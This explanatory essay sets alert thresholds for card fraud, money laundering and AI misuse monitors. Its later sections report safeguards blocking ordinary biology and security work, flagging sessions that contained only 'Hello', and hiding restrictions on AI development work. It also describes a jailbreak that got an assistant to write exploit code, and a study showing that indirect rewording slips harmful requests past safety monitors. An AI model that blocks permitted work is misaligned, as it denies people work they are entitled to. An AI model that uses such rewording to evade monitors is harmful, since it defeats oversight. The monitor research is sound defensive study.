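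Undersampling also sets a cost ratio implicitly. Flagging at 50% on balanced scores is the same as flagging when the true probability reaches the base rate, π, so the implied cost ratio is (1 − π)/π, as with Youden's index. That ratio is about 66 in the data that Correa Bahnsen and colleagues used. Their random forest saved 57% when they trained it on a balanced sample and ignored costs, compared with 33% on the full data. Presumably a ratio of 66 was closer to the real costs than the ratio of 1 in ordinary training. At a base rate of 0.2%, balancing the sample would imply a ratio of about 500 without anyone having chosen it.

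The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a bank that simply investigates the most suspicious payments each day will pick the same ones without it. A bank that calculates its threshold from costs does need the correction.

### A hundred cards a day

Many banks work from a ranked list of suspicious payments because they have a limited number of investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described such a system with the help of an industrial partner. A payment must first pass basic checks, such as the PIN and the balance, within milliseconds. Fixed rules then block clearly fraudulent payments, and these rules have to be very precise because they act automatically. After the bank has authorised a payment, hand-written scoring rules and a trained classifier rate how suspicious it looks. One example rule gives a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another one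 on a different continent. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and block any card that turns out to be compromised.

In experiments by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues on more than 75 million online payments, investigators could check 100 cards a day, so the threshold was the hundredth-highest card score each day. The researchers are sceptical of methods that penalise misses heavily, because these can produce more false alarms than investigators can handle. They recommend judging a system by its precision among the cards that investigators check. This precision varied with the base rate, as any precision does. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

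*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows that when a bank can review only a fixed number of payments, the best rule is still a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, set at the level that just fills that capacity. This result is based on the number of frauds, not their size. To save the most money, a bank should rank payments by the probability of fraud times the amount, so that a 5% chance of losing €2,000 comes before a 50% chance of losing €20.

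Even when a bank can check only a fixed number of cards, it should still compare costs to judge whether that number is right. Suppose the hundredth card has a 10% chance of fraud with €300 at stake, and a check costs €5. The check saves €30 on average, so the next cards on the list are probably worth checking too, which would mean the bank has too few investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that detection improved when investigators could check more cards, and they suggest that companies weigh this improvement against the cost of hiring.

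Time limits make the problem harder. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a completed transfer is final. In 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank can let a transfer through, block it, or hold it for a reviewer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If nobody reviews it in time, it goes through, even if it is fraudulent. In the simulation, scheduling reviewers for the hours when payments arrive reduced the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2%, with no extra staff time.

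With the full team, a fixed threshold did better than a rule that took queue length into account, but it lost that advantage when the team was halved. The exact results depend on assumptions, including that blocking an honest transfer does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. But the simulation suggests that the best threshold depends on how busy the reviewers are at that moment, which the basic cost rule leaves out.

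### Labels that arrive late and selectively

To set a threshold from data, a bank has to know which past payments were fraudulent. Investigators find this out quickly, but only for the cards they check. For other cards, the bank waits for customers to notice and dispute charges they don't recognise. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, for example a month, the bank labels it as genuine.

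The quick labels cover only payments that the classifier scored as suspicious, so a bank that estimated its base rate from them would get a figure many times too high. They include almost no payments below the threshold, so the bank also can't use them to estimate how many frauds the system misses. The late labels cover all payments, but criminals may have changed their methods by the time the labels arrive.

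Dal Pozzolo and colleagues dealt with this by training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the late labels, then averaging the two probabilities. This found more compromised cards among the hundred than a single classifier trained on all the labels, because the late labels greatly outnumber the investigators'. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels was the worst at ranking payments overall but good at ranking the most suspicious ones, which are the only ones investigators have the capacity to check. When the researchers joined data from different months to create a sudden change in fraud patterns, the precision of the averaged classifier fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for one trained only on late labels.

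They also tried a standard statistical correction for unrepresentative samples, which gives less weight to overrepresented kinds of cases, but it made the results worse. The overrepresented cases were the likely frauds, so the correction reduced the influence of the examples most useful for training the classifier.

Some labels stay wrong however long the bank waits. If the system misses a fraudulent payment and the cardholder overlooks it too, the payment enters the training data as genuine. The bank then underestimates how much fraud it misses and trains its next classifier to treat similar payments as genuine.

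### A law that changed the cost ratio

The cost to a bank of missing a fraud depends partly on who has to pay for it, which a law can change. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by posing as the bank or selling a fake investment. Before October 2024, British banks reimbursed these victims under a voluntary code that many firms had not signed. Since then, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A firm may deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who did not take enough care, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers.

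Suppose holding up an honest £2,000 transfer costs a bank £10 in staff time and goodwill. A bank that never reimbursed anyone would lose no money when it missed a fraud, so on financial grounds alone it should flag nothing. If it has to pay half of the loss, a correct flag saves it £1,000, so R is 100 and the threshold is about 1%. The same applies to the receiving bank, which previously had little financial reason to look for criminals' accounts among its own customers. If one bank had to bear the whole loss instead of half, R would be 200 and its threshold about 0.5%.

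The £85,000 cap also affects the threshold, because missing a £500,000 scam costs the sending bank no more than missing an £85,000 one, unless the bank chooses to pay extra. But Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that more than 99% of reimbursable claims and over 95% of their value fall under the cap.

Frontier Economics reports that some banks responded to the new costs by moving away from simple limits on transfer size towards checks that also use the type of scam and the customer's risk. One firm outside the old code said the rule was the main reason it invested in new machine-learning models and a system for holding risky payments. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. The evaluation doesn't give banks' thresholds before and after the rule, so it can't show whether the thresholds moved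 by as much as the formula implies.

In the first year, the value of APP scams was about 21%, or £73 million, below its 2023 level. The share of all scam losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. The falls were largest at firms that had the most fraud before, which suggests that the rule caused at least part of the decline. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Some criminals may also have switched to scams that the rule does not cover. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although they were already growing before the rule took effect.

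UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, reads the trend differently. It replied that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud", and its figures show more claims in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens and includes only scams that victims report within six months. Frontier's method is better for judging a rule with a known starting date, but it misses many investment scams, which may take victims 18 months on average to report. So the 21% figure applies mainly to scams that people notice quickly.

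Victims got back 88% of the money in reimbursable claims, or £316 million, over the first 18 months of the reimbursement scheme, according to data the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) updated in July. *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the regulator's statement on the evaluation, reports no evidence that customers became reckless once banks had to pay or that firms left the market, both of which some had predicted. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. Treatment still varies between firms, and the regulator planned to consult on this before the end of 2026.

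### Why card fraud suits the rule

Two features of payment fraud make these calculations possible. The first is that losses are in money and have a limit. A missed card fraud costs roughly the amount of the payment, or at worst what the thief can spend before someone blocks the card. In Elkan's example, this keeps R below 50 and the threshold above 2%, which is high enough for a bank to check its scores against actual outcomes. Among 500 payments with a 2% chance of fraud, about ten should be fraudulent. A large bank can collect 500 such payments quickly, but not the 100,000 it would need to expect ten frauds at a threshold of 0.01%.

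The second is that most frauds have a victim who eventually complains. Cardholders can check their statements and claim refunds, so the bank learns about many of the frauds it missed without looking for them. Those reports let it estimate recall and the base rate across all its payments, including the ones it never flagged. Where victims are slow to realise what has happened, as with investment scams, the estimates are much less reliable, even though the losses are still measured in pounds.

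## How banks set alert thresholds for money laundering

Money laundering means passing criminal income through accounts and businesses until it looks legitimate. The law requires banks to look for it, but they have much less information than they do with card fraud. Nobody complains about a missed case, because the customer is the criminal, and the bank seldom finds out whether a suspicion was correct. The bank loses no money on the laundering itself and may even earn fees, though it risks a fine if a regulator later decides that its monitoring was poor. The harm falls on the victims of the underlying crime. In all these respects, money laundering resembles AI misuse more closely than card fraud does.

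### From customer to report

*Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, describes the usual procedure. The bank first rates each new customer's risk as low, medium or high and places the customer in a peer group, so it knows what behaviour to expect. Cash deposits of €50,000 a week may be normal for a supermarket but very strange for a student.

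Next the bank writes scenarios of criminal behaviour and turns them into rules. In smurfing, for example, a group splits a large sum into small deposits in different accounts and then forwards the money to a single account abroad. A rule against this might raise an alert when a customer sends on more than 90% of a deposit within seven days, although criminals can escape it by waiting until the eighth day. Such a rule has several thresholds, including the amount, the number of transfers and the period, whereas a statistical score needs only one.

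An analyst quickly checks each alert and closes it if the activity looks legitimate. The rest become cases, which more experienced investigators examine in detail. The bank then decides whether to report them to the authorities. US banks report a case by filing a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The general minimum for a report is $5,000, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

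Banks spent an average of 21 hours on each report, according to a survey described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. That is ten times FinCEN's estimate, which left out some of the work of reviewing alerts and building cases.

### Testing just above and just below the line

A bank can't calculate what share of money laundering its monitoring catches, because nobody knows how much passed through the bank. *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for examiners at the US national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes a common substitute. In above-the-line testing, the bank counts how many of its alerts led to further investigation or a report. In below-the-line testing, investigators review a sample of activity that raised no alert as if it had raised one. If they find too many suspicious cases, the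 threshold is too high.

Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer deposits at least €10,000 in cash in a month and sends most of it abroad. Over the past year, 20,000 cases fell just short, with deposits between €8,000 and €10,000. The bank accepts that up to 4% of the cases in this band may be suspicious, and it wants the whole 95% confidence interval for that share to lie below 4%. The table shows some possible results.

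| Sample | Suspicious | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 just below the line | 5 | 2% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| 500 just below the line | 10 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| 250 just above the line | 15 | 6% | 3.4% to 9.7% |
| 250 just above the line | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.5% |

The intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method, which Vis describes as the standard exact method. For the first row, the upper limit is the true share at which a sample of 250 would contain five or fewer suspicious cases only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the share at which it would contain five or more only 2.5% of the time. If investigators find no suspicious cases in a sample of n, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

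With 5 suspicious cases in 250, the band fails the test even though the best estimate is only 2%. The band could contain about 130 to 920 suspicious cases. The bank can lower the line to €8,000 and test the next band down, or it can pay for a larger sample. If the bank had planned 500 reviews and found ten suspicious cases, the line could stay where it is. Adding another 250 reviews only after the first sample fails is less sound, because it gives the band a second chance to pass by luck.

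If 15 of the 250 cases sampled above the line, between €10,000 and €12,000, are suspicious, the bank has reason to keep reviewing alerts in that range. If none are, at most about 1.5% of all alerts in the range are suspicious, and the bank could raise the line to €12,000 and stop reviewing alerts below that amount.

Sampling close to the line suits the cost rule, which concerns the cases right at the threshold. A bank that accepts a 4% share of missed cases just below the line implicitly sets R at 24. In practice, banks seldom start from R. Vis defines a risk tolerance level, the highest share of missed cases that the bank will accept at a given level of confidence. This level comes from the bank's general appetite for risk. The tolerance also depends on where the sample comes from. A 4% limit is far looser when the sample is drawn from everything below the line, because most of it would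 be ordinary payments.

The bank may have to test several possible thresholds. Vis used artificial data to compare five ways of searching for the right one, and bisection needed the fewest reviews. It tests the middle candidate, discards the higher or lower half depending on the result, and repeats this with the remaining candidates. With 20 candidates and 264 reviews per test, this takes at most five tests, or 1,320 reviews, compared with 5,280 for testing all of them. The method relies on suspicious cases becoming steadily more common as the amounts rise, and real transactions may not follow this pattern.

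Neither test shows who is laundering money, because the investigators judge only whether a case looks suspicious. A launderer with convincing invoices therefore counts as a correct pass. A sample from just below €10,000 also gives no information about a group that keeps its deposits at €3,000, or about a scheme that none of the rules covers.

Banks are not supposed to set a high threshold because they have too few investigators. Many card-fraud teams check as many suspicious cases as they have time for, but BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) warns that US regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let staffing determine their test results. If a bank's below-the-line sample turns up too many suspicious cases, the bank is supposed to lower the threshold and hire more investigators to handle the extra alerts.

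### Are 90% to 95% of alerts false?

People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. The best public data behind the claim come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is about 4 reports per 100 alerts, which suggests that around 96% of alerts led to no report.

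The 4% ratio is rough. One report can draw on several alerts, so more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to a report. But some reports start with a tip from a bank employee instead of an alert, which makes the ratio overstate the share of alerts that contributed.

Banks also call the figure a false-positive rate, which is confusing because it is 1 minus precision. The actual false-positive rate is probably much lower, because most customers never trigger an alert.

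A "false" alert is only one that did not lead the bank to file a report. The OCC handbook defines a false positive as an alert on activity that turned out not to require a report. Some of those customers may well be laundering money but have an explanation that satisfied the analyst. A report doesn't prove that the customer is guilty, either. Among the surveyed banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. If that held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 would have led to such a question. Even these questions don't measure guilt, because the police can use a report without contacting the bank.

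The figure is evidence about the bank's workload, but it isn't enough to determine whether the thresholds are too low. A precision of 4% would be acceptable if a missed case were harmful enough.

### What US regulators ask of thresholds

From 2011, the main US document on the subject was a guidance letter on model risk known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered all kinds of statistical models, including those for credit and trading. As quoted in the OCC handbook, the letter divided validation into three parts: checking that the design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its output with actual outcomes. Validators were to be independent of the model's builders, and banks were to review each model at least once a year.

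Banks cannot properly compare a model's output with real outcomes for money laundering. The *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies, acknowledged that information about real outcomes is often missing. It also accepted that most of these models favour "coverage over efficiency", so a bank may choose to put up with more alerts in order to miss less. In this non-binding statement, the agencies still expected prudent banks to test their "filtering criteria and thresholds" periodically and to have someone independent validate the system.

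Both documents lapsed on 17 April 2026, when the agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It still recommends independent challenge, monitoring and comparison with real outcomes. But its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and so probably excludes many of the rules banks use against laundering. The guidance also leaves out generative AI. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the OCC handbook among the documents withdrawn that day, so the handbook's description of above- and below-the-line testing is no longer official guidance.

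Banks still have a legal duty to run a reasonable programme against money laundering, and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. None of these documents gives a threshold or an acceptable rate of misses, so each bank has to justify its own. Testing the threshold remains an obvious way to do that.

### Do banks report too much?

The main objection to the system is that banks choose thresholds to protect themselves rather than to catch criminals. Baer (2017), testifying to Congress for the banking industry, argued that compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to raise as many alerts and file as many reports as possible. If a customer turns out to be a criminal, having already filed a report protects the bank, whereas a needless report takes only some staff time.

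The cost rule shows how this can happen. Suppose that investigating and reporting a case costs the bank $1,000, and that failing to report a launderer carries a 10% risk of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so the bank should report anyone with at least a 1% chance of being a launderer. If reporting a launderer would prevent only $10,000 of harm, the right threshold for society would be 10%, or higher once police time and the trouble for innocent customers are included. If fines were small or unlikely, the bank would report too little.

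Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, formalizes the argument that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, so that more reports can mean less information. For example, if the police receive 1,000 reports, of which 20% are about real launderers, and have time to read them all, they will find 200 launderers. If banks that fear fines then add 9,000 weaker reports, of which 2% are about real launderers, and the police can't tell the two kinds apart, the 1,000 reports they have time to read will lead them to only about 38 launderers. The American Bankers Association has proposed letting banks mark their highest-priority reports, which would help the police decide which to read first.

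Evidence from Italy partly contradicts the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reporting before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure can therefore produce useful information, at least where banks had been reporting too little, but heavier pressure on a bank that already reports a great deal may not.

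In Britain the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, examined reports in which a bank or other firm asks for permission to go ahead with a suspicious transaction. The Law Gazette reported that 15% of them did not meet the legal test of suspicion and that nearly half had no objective grounds. These are the most urgent reports, but according to Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious Activity Reports* they made up only 22,691 of the 463,938 filed in 2017–18, so the 15% may not apply to the rest.

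The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the US keeps growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Casinos, money-transfer firms and others file them as well as banks, and many concern fraud. In response to criticism that nobody uses the reports, FinCEN says that government agencies searched its data 63.9 million times that year, and that 39% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime had links to suspicious activity reports or to the routine reports that banks file on large cash transactions. In its survey of about 1,400 users, 91% found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

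A link between a report and an investigation is weak evidence that the report helped. With millions of new reports a year, many suspects will appear in the database however well or badly banks set their thresholds. The share of investigations that begin with a report is more informative. In the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 88.6% of newly opened criminal investigations had a related filing, but only 11.7% started from one. About nine in ten of those started from a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that FinCEN also leaves out the cost to the institutions that file, which Cato estimates at $59 billion. Nobody can compare that cost with the crimes prevented, because the government has no consistent way of tracking outcomes. GAO urged it to close this gap in 2024.

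Regulators have partly accepted the criticism. FinCEN and most of the banking agencies proposed in April, and the Federal Reserve in July, that supervisors concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). If a single missed case became less likely to bring a penalty, R would fall for the bank, and it could raise its thresholds. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Heavy fines for deliberate violations have continued, including $125 million against a UBS brokerage in August.

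## Putting a cost on misses and false alarms in AI monitoring

A bank can usually take the cost of a missed card fraud from the amount of the payment, but an AI company has no such figure for a missed harmful request. Most harmful requests that a monitor misses cause no harm, and a very few might lead to a disaster, so the company has to estimate the average cost of a miss from guesses.

### Five factors in the cost of a miss

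The numerator of the cost ratio R is the harm that a flag would prevent. For a harmful request, this is the product of five factors:

- the chance that the person would act on the answer;
- the chance that the model answers at all, since it may refuse without any help from the monitor;
- the help the answer adds, meaning how much it raises the plan's chance of success compared with other sources, including other AI models;
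- the severity of the harm if the plan succeeds;
- the chance that a flag would stop the person from getting this help, for example by rephrasing the request.

Dividing the product by the cost of a false alarm gives R.

The first factor is hard to measure because a request with dangerous content can come from a novelist or a curious teenager. Some people who ask are serious. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected rogue actors got around Anthropic's regional access controls. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes them as scientists and state-backed research groups. These cases show that the chance is above zero, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar requests came from people who would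 never have acted.

The evidence on added help is better, because testers can give the same task to several models. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The added help was close to zero, so these misses have almost no cost under the formula. In biology, however, Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

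The June misses still had serious consequences for the company. The US government responded to the Amazon report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The small harm from this technique would hardly justify those extra false alarms, but the risk of another suspension might. Banks that fear fines for missed money laundering have a similar incentive to flag too many transactions.

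Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, or techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion is close to added help. The scale can rank misses but can't put a cost on them, because its scores are not amounts of money and none of them covers the chance that a person would act.

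### A scam email and a dangerous pathogen

The table gives a tenfold range for each factor in two cases, a request for a convincing scam email and a request for help producing a dangerous pathogen. All the figures are assumptions. The harm in the second case corresponds to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each.

| | Scam email | Dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person would act | 10% to 100% | 0.1% to 1% |
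| Chance that the model answers | 10% to 100% | 10% to 100% |
| Added chance of success | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Harm if the plan succeeds | $1,000 to $10,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| Chance that a flag prevents it | 5% to 50% | 10% to 100% |
| Harm prevented per correct flag | $0.005 to $500 | $100 to $10 million |

If a false alarm costs $1 in lost time, the last row also gives the range of R. For the scam email, R runs from 0.005 to 500, so the chance of harm at which the company should flag a request falls from 99.5% to 0.2%. For the pathogen, R runs from 100 to 10 million, and the threshold falls from about 1% to 1 in 10 million.

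Five factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 10 make their product uncertain by a factor of 100,000. The extremes are unlikely, because all five guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, R for the pathogen has a 90% chance of lying between about 2,700 and 360,000, which is still a range of more than a factor of 100. The errors may not be independent, since someone who overestimates how many people would act may also overestimate how much the model helps them.

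The difference between the two cases is larger than this uncertainty. The middle of the range for R is about 1.6 for the scam email and about 32,000 for the pathogen, which is 20,000 times as high. A company that doesn't know whether R for a pathogen is 5,000 or 50,000 can still be fairly confident that the two cases need different thresholds. It can set different thresholds by using a separate classifier for each subject, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity and biology.

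### Requests the model would have refused

The chance that the model answers causes a further problem because it varies by request and is related to whether the monitor catches the request. Karne (2026) measured this relation in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

The experiment used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. A language model rewrote them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Two other language models checked that the aim had stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

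Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in an indirect one. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original requests to check whether the indirect versions were simply milder requests that the model was right to answer. For 297 of the 344, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

Karne tested seven monitors. Four are language models that read the prompt, and two are probes that read Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows recall on the indirect versions.

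| Monitor | All 647 requests | Requests Gemma refused | Requests Gemma answered | Refused ÷ answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

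At the common 1% false-positive rate, every monitor caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The gap is uncertain for gpt-oss-safeguard, because its confidence interval reaches down to 1.0, but its ratio on the direct versions was 2.0.

Average recall therefore overstates how much harm a monitor prevents. The attention probe flagged 45% of the indirect requests. At that rate, it would have caught about 153 of the 340 that Gemma answered, but it caught only about 75. Its other 218 or so flags fell on requests that Gemma refused anyway. For Llama Guard 3, the same calculation gives 51, but it caught only about 14. The attention probe's recall on the blunt versions was 99%, but Gemma answered only 12 of those requests, so the probe could have prevented at most 12 harmful answers.

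Lowering the threshold narrows the gap but doesn't close it. As Karne raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10%, the average ratio for the four language-model monitors fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Even at 10%, the monitors let through more than a third of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. Combining monitors also helped little. At a total false-positive rate of 1%, no pair in which either monitor could raise a flag beat the best single monitor, because the monitors tended to miss the same requests.

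The likely reason is that both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text, it flagged 100% of answered requests, up from 26%. Retraining Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless examples at all three levels of directness raised its recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%, and it flagged 1.1% of harmless indirect requests. Retraining with only the harmful examples rewritten raised recall to 98%, but the monitor wrongly flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests.

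These results come from single English prompts in public test sets, not from real traffic. With a second target model, Qwen3-32B, three of the four language-model monitors showed the same pattern, but the fourth, gpt-oss-safeguard, had a ratio of 1.0 on indirect requests. The rewriting model refused to rewrite requests in the most sensitive categories, so the evidence is weaker for requests like the pathogen example. The text monitors received only the prompt, so a classifier that also reads the answer, as Anthropic's does, might miss fewer harmful requests.

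The cost rule can account for how often the model answers each type of request, much as banks account for the size of a payment. A company could estimate that share and multiply the cost of a miss by it. If the model answers 2% of blunt requests and 53% of indirect ones, a miss on an indirect request is more than 25 times as costly, other things being equal, so indirect requests should have a lower threshold on the probability of harm. Flags on refused requests still have some value, because they can reveal a user who will try again in softer words.

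### What false alarms cost and who bears them

A dollar per false alarm is also a guess, and the complaints about Fable 5 in 2026 suggest it is too low for some users. At first the most visible harm was lost work. According to Silicon Canals, the model sent a question about mitochondria to a weaker model, and a researcher in disease modelling saw the biology classifier fire on sessions whose only input was "Hello". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. This is worse for users than a blocked question, because they may have to reconstruct what the model was doing.

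Other false alarms disadvantage users without their knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first hid its restrictions on AI development work from users. The company apologised, said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restrictions visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a related problem for evaluators, who had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task because Claude Code recorded a switch to a weaker model in a separate log.

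Some customers leave, or at least spread their work among several suppliers. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how Claude found a security flaw in his own product, but the safeguards then stopped it from helping to fix the flaw. He finished the work with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. We can't tell from one blog post how many customers do this, but a criminal can switch models just as easily, so the chance that a flag prevents harm may be low.

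Monitoring reduces privacy in two ways, and only one affects the threshold. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. That loss of privacy was the same however many requests the classifier flagged, so it affects whether monitoring is worthwhile but not where to set the threshold. If a person reads a conversation because of a flag, the loss of privacy belongs in the cost of each false alarm. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in storage that the business customer controls, with the customer's own staff doing any human review by default. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model without any data retention.

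False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. At the false-positive rates that Google measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a cyberattack classifier, a programmer who sends 50 ordinary coding prompts a day would trigger about one false alarm a week, while a security specialist who asks 50 harmless questions that resemble attacks would trigger seven a day. An average false-positive rate doesn't show this difference, because specialists send only a small part of the traffic.

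Security professionals made this complaint within a day of Fable 5's launch. Matt Suiche, who works at a start-up, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the model treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and downgraded the user. He still thought it was reasonable to start with strict limits and relax them later, according to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026).

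Biologists had more to lose, because Fable 5 blocked nearly all requests in their subject. Anthropic defended the block by arguing that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months, which would have hurt users in every other field. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Legitimate work in these subjects is hard to separate from misuse. For example, scientists had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom to develop the blood-pressure drug captopril.

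Anthropic has answered the complaints by reducing false alarms and by offering vetted professionals a version with fewer restrictions. In September, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with the earlier safeguards on Fable 5. Part of that fall came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported another drop in November. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks can't confirm that because it doesn't measure misses.

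Vetted access also burdens legitimate users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted Mythos. The engineer in the blog post objected that applicants for the cybersecurity programme must show identity documents, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention, and may still be rejected. The programme moves part of the burden of false alarms from each request to a single application, which a hospital or security firm can handle more easily than someone who needs to fix one bug.

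R can change considerably when a few false alarms account for most of the cost. Suppose 99% of false alarms cost $1 each and 1% cost $500 because a specialist loses half a day. The average is then about $6, and R is about a sixth of what it would be if every false alarm cost $1. If a false alarm also leaves a security hole open, its cost includes part of the harm that monitoring is meant to prevent.

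### When the cost of a miss has no limit

When R is very large, the rule gives results that few companies would accept. At the top of the pathogen range, R is 10 million. With that R and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the best threshold in the two-bell-curve example is 0.85, and the monitor flags about 20% of harmless requests. On 10 million requests, that is about 2 million false alarms, or nearly 20,000 for each harmful request caught. If the possible harm were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, R would be a billion and the monitor would flag 62% of harmless requests. As the cost of a miss grows without limit, the probability threshold falls to zero and the monitor flags everything.

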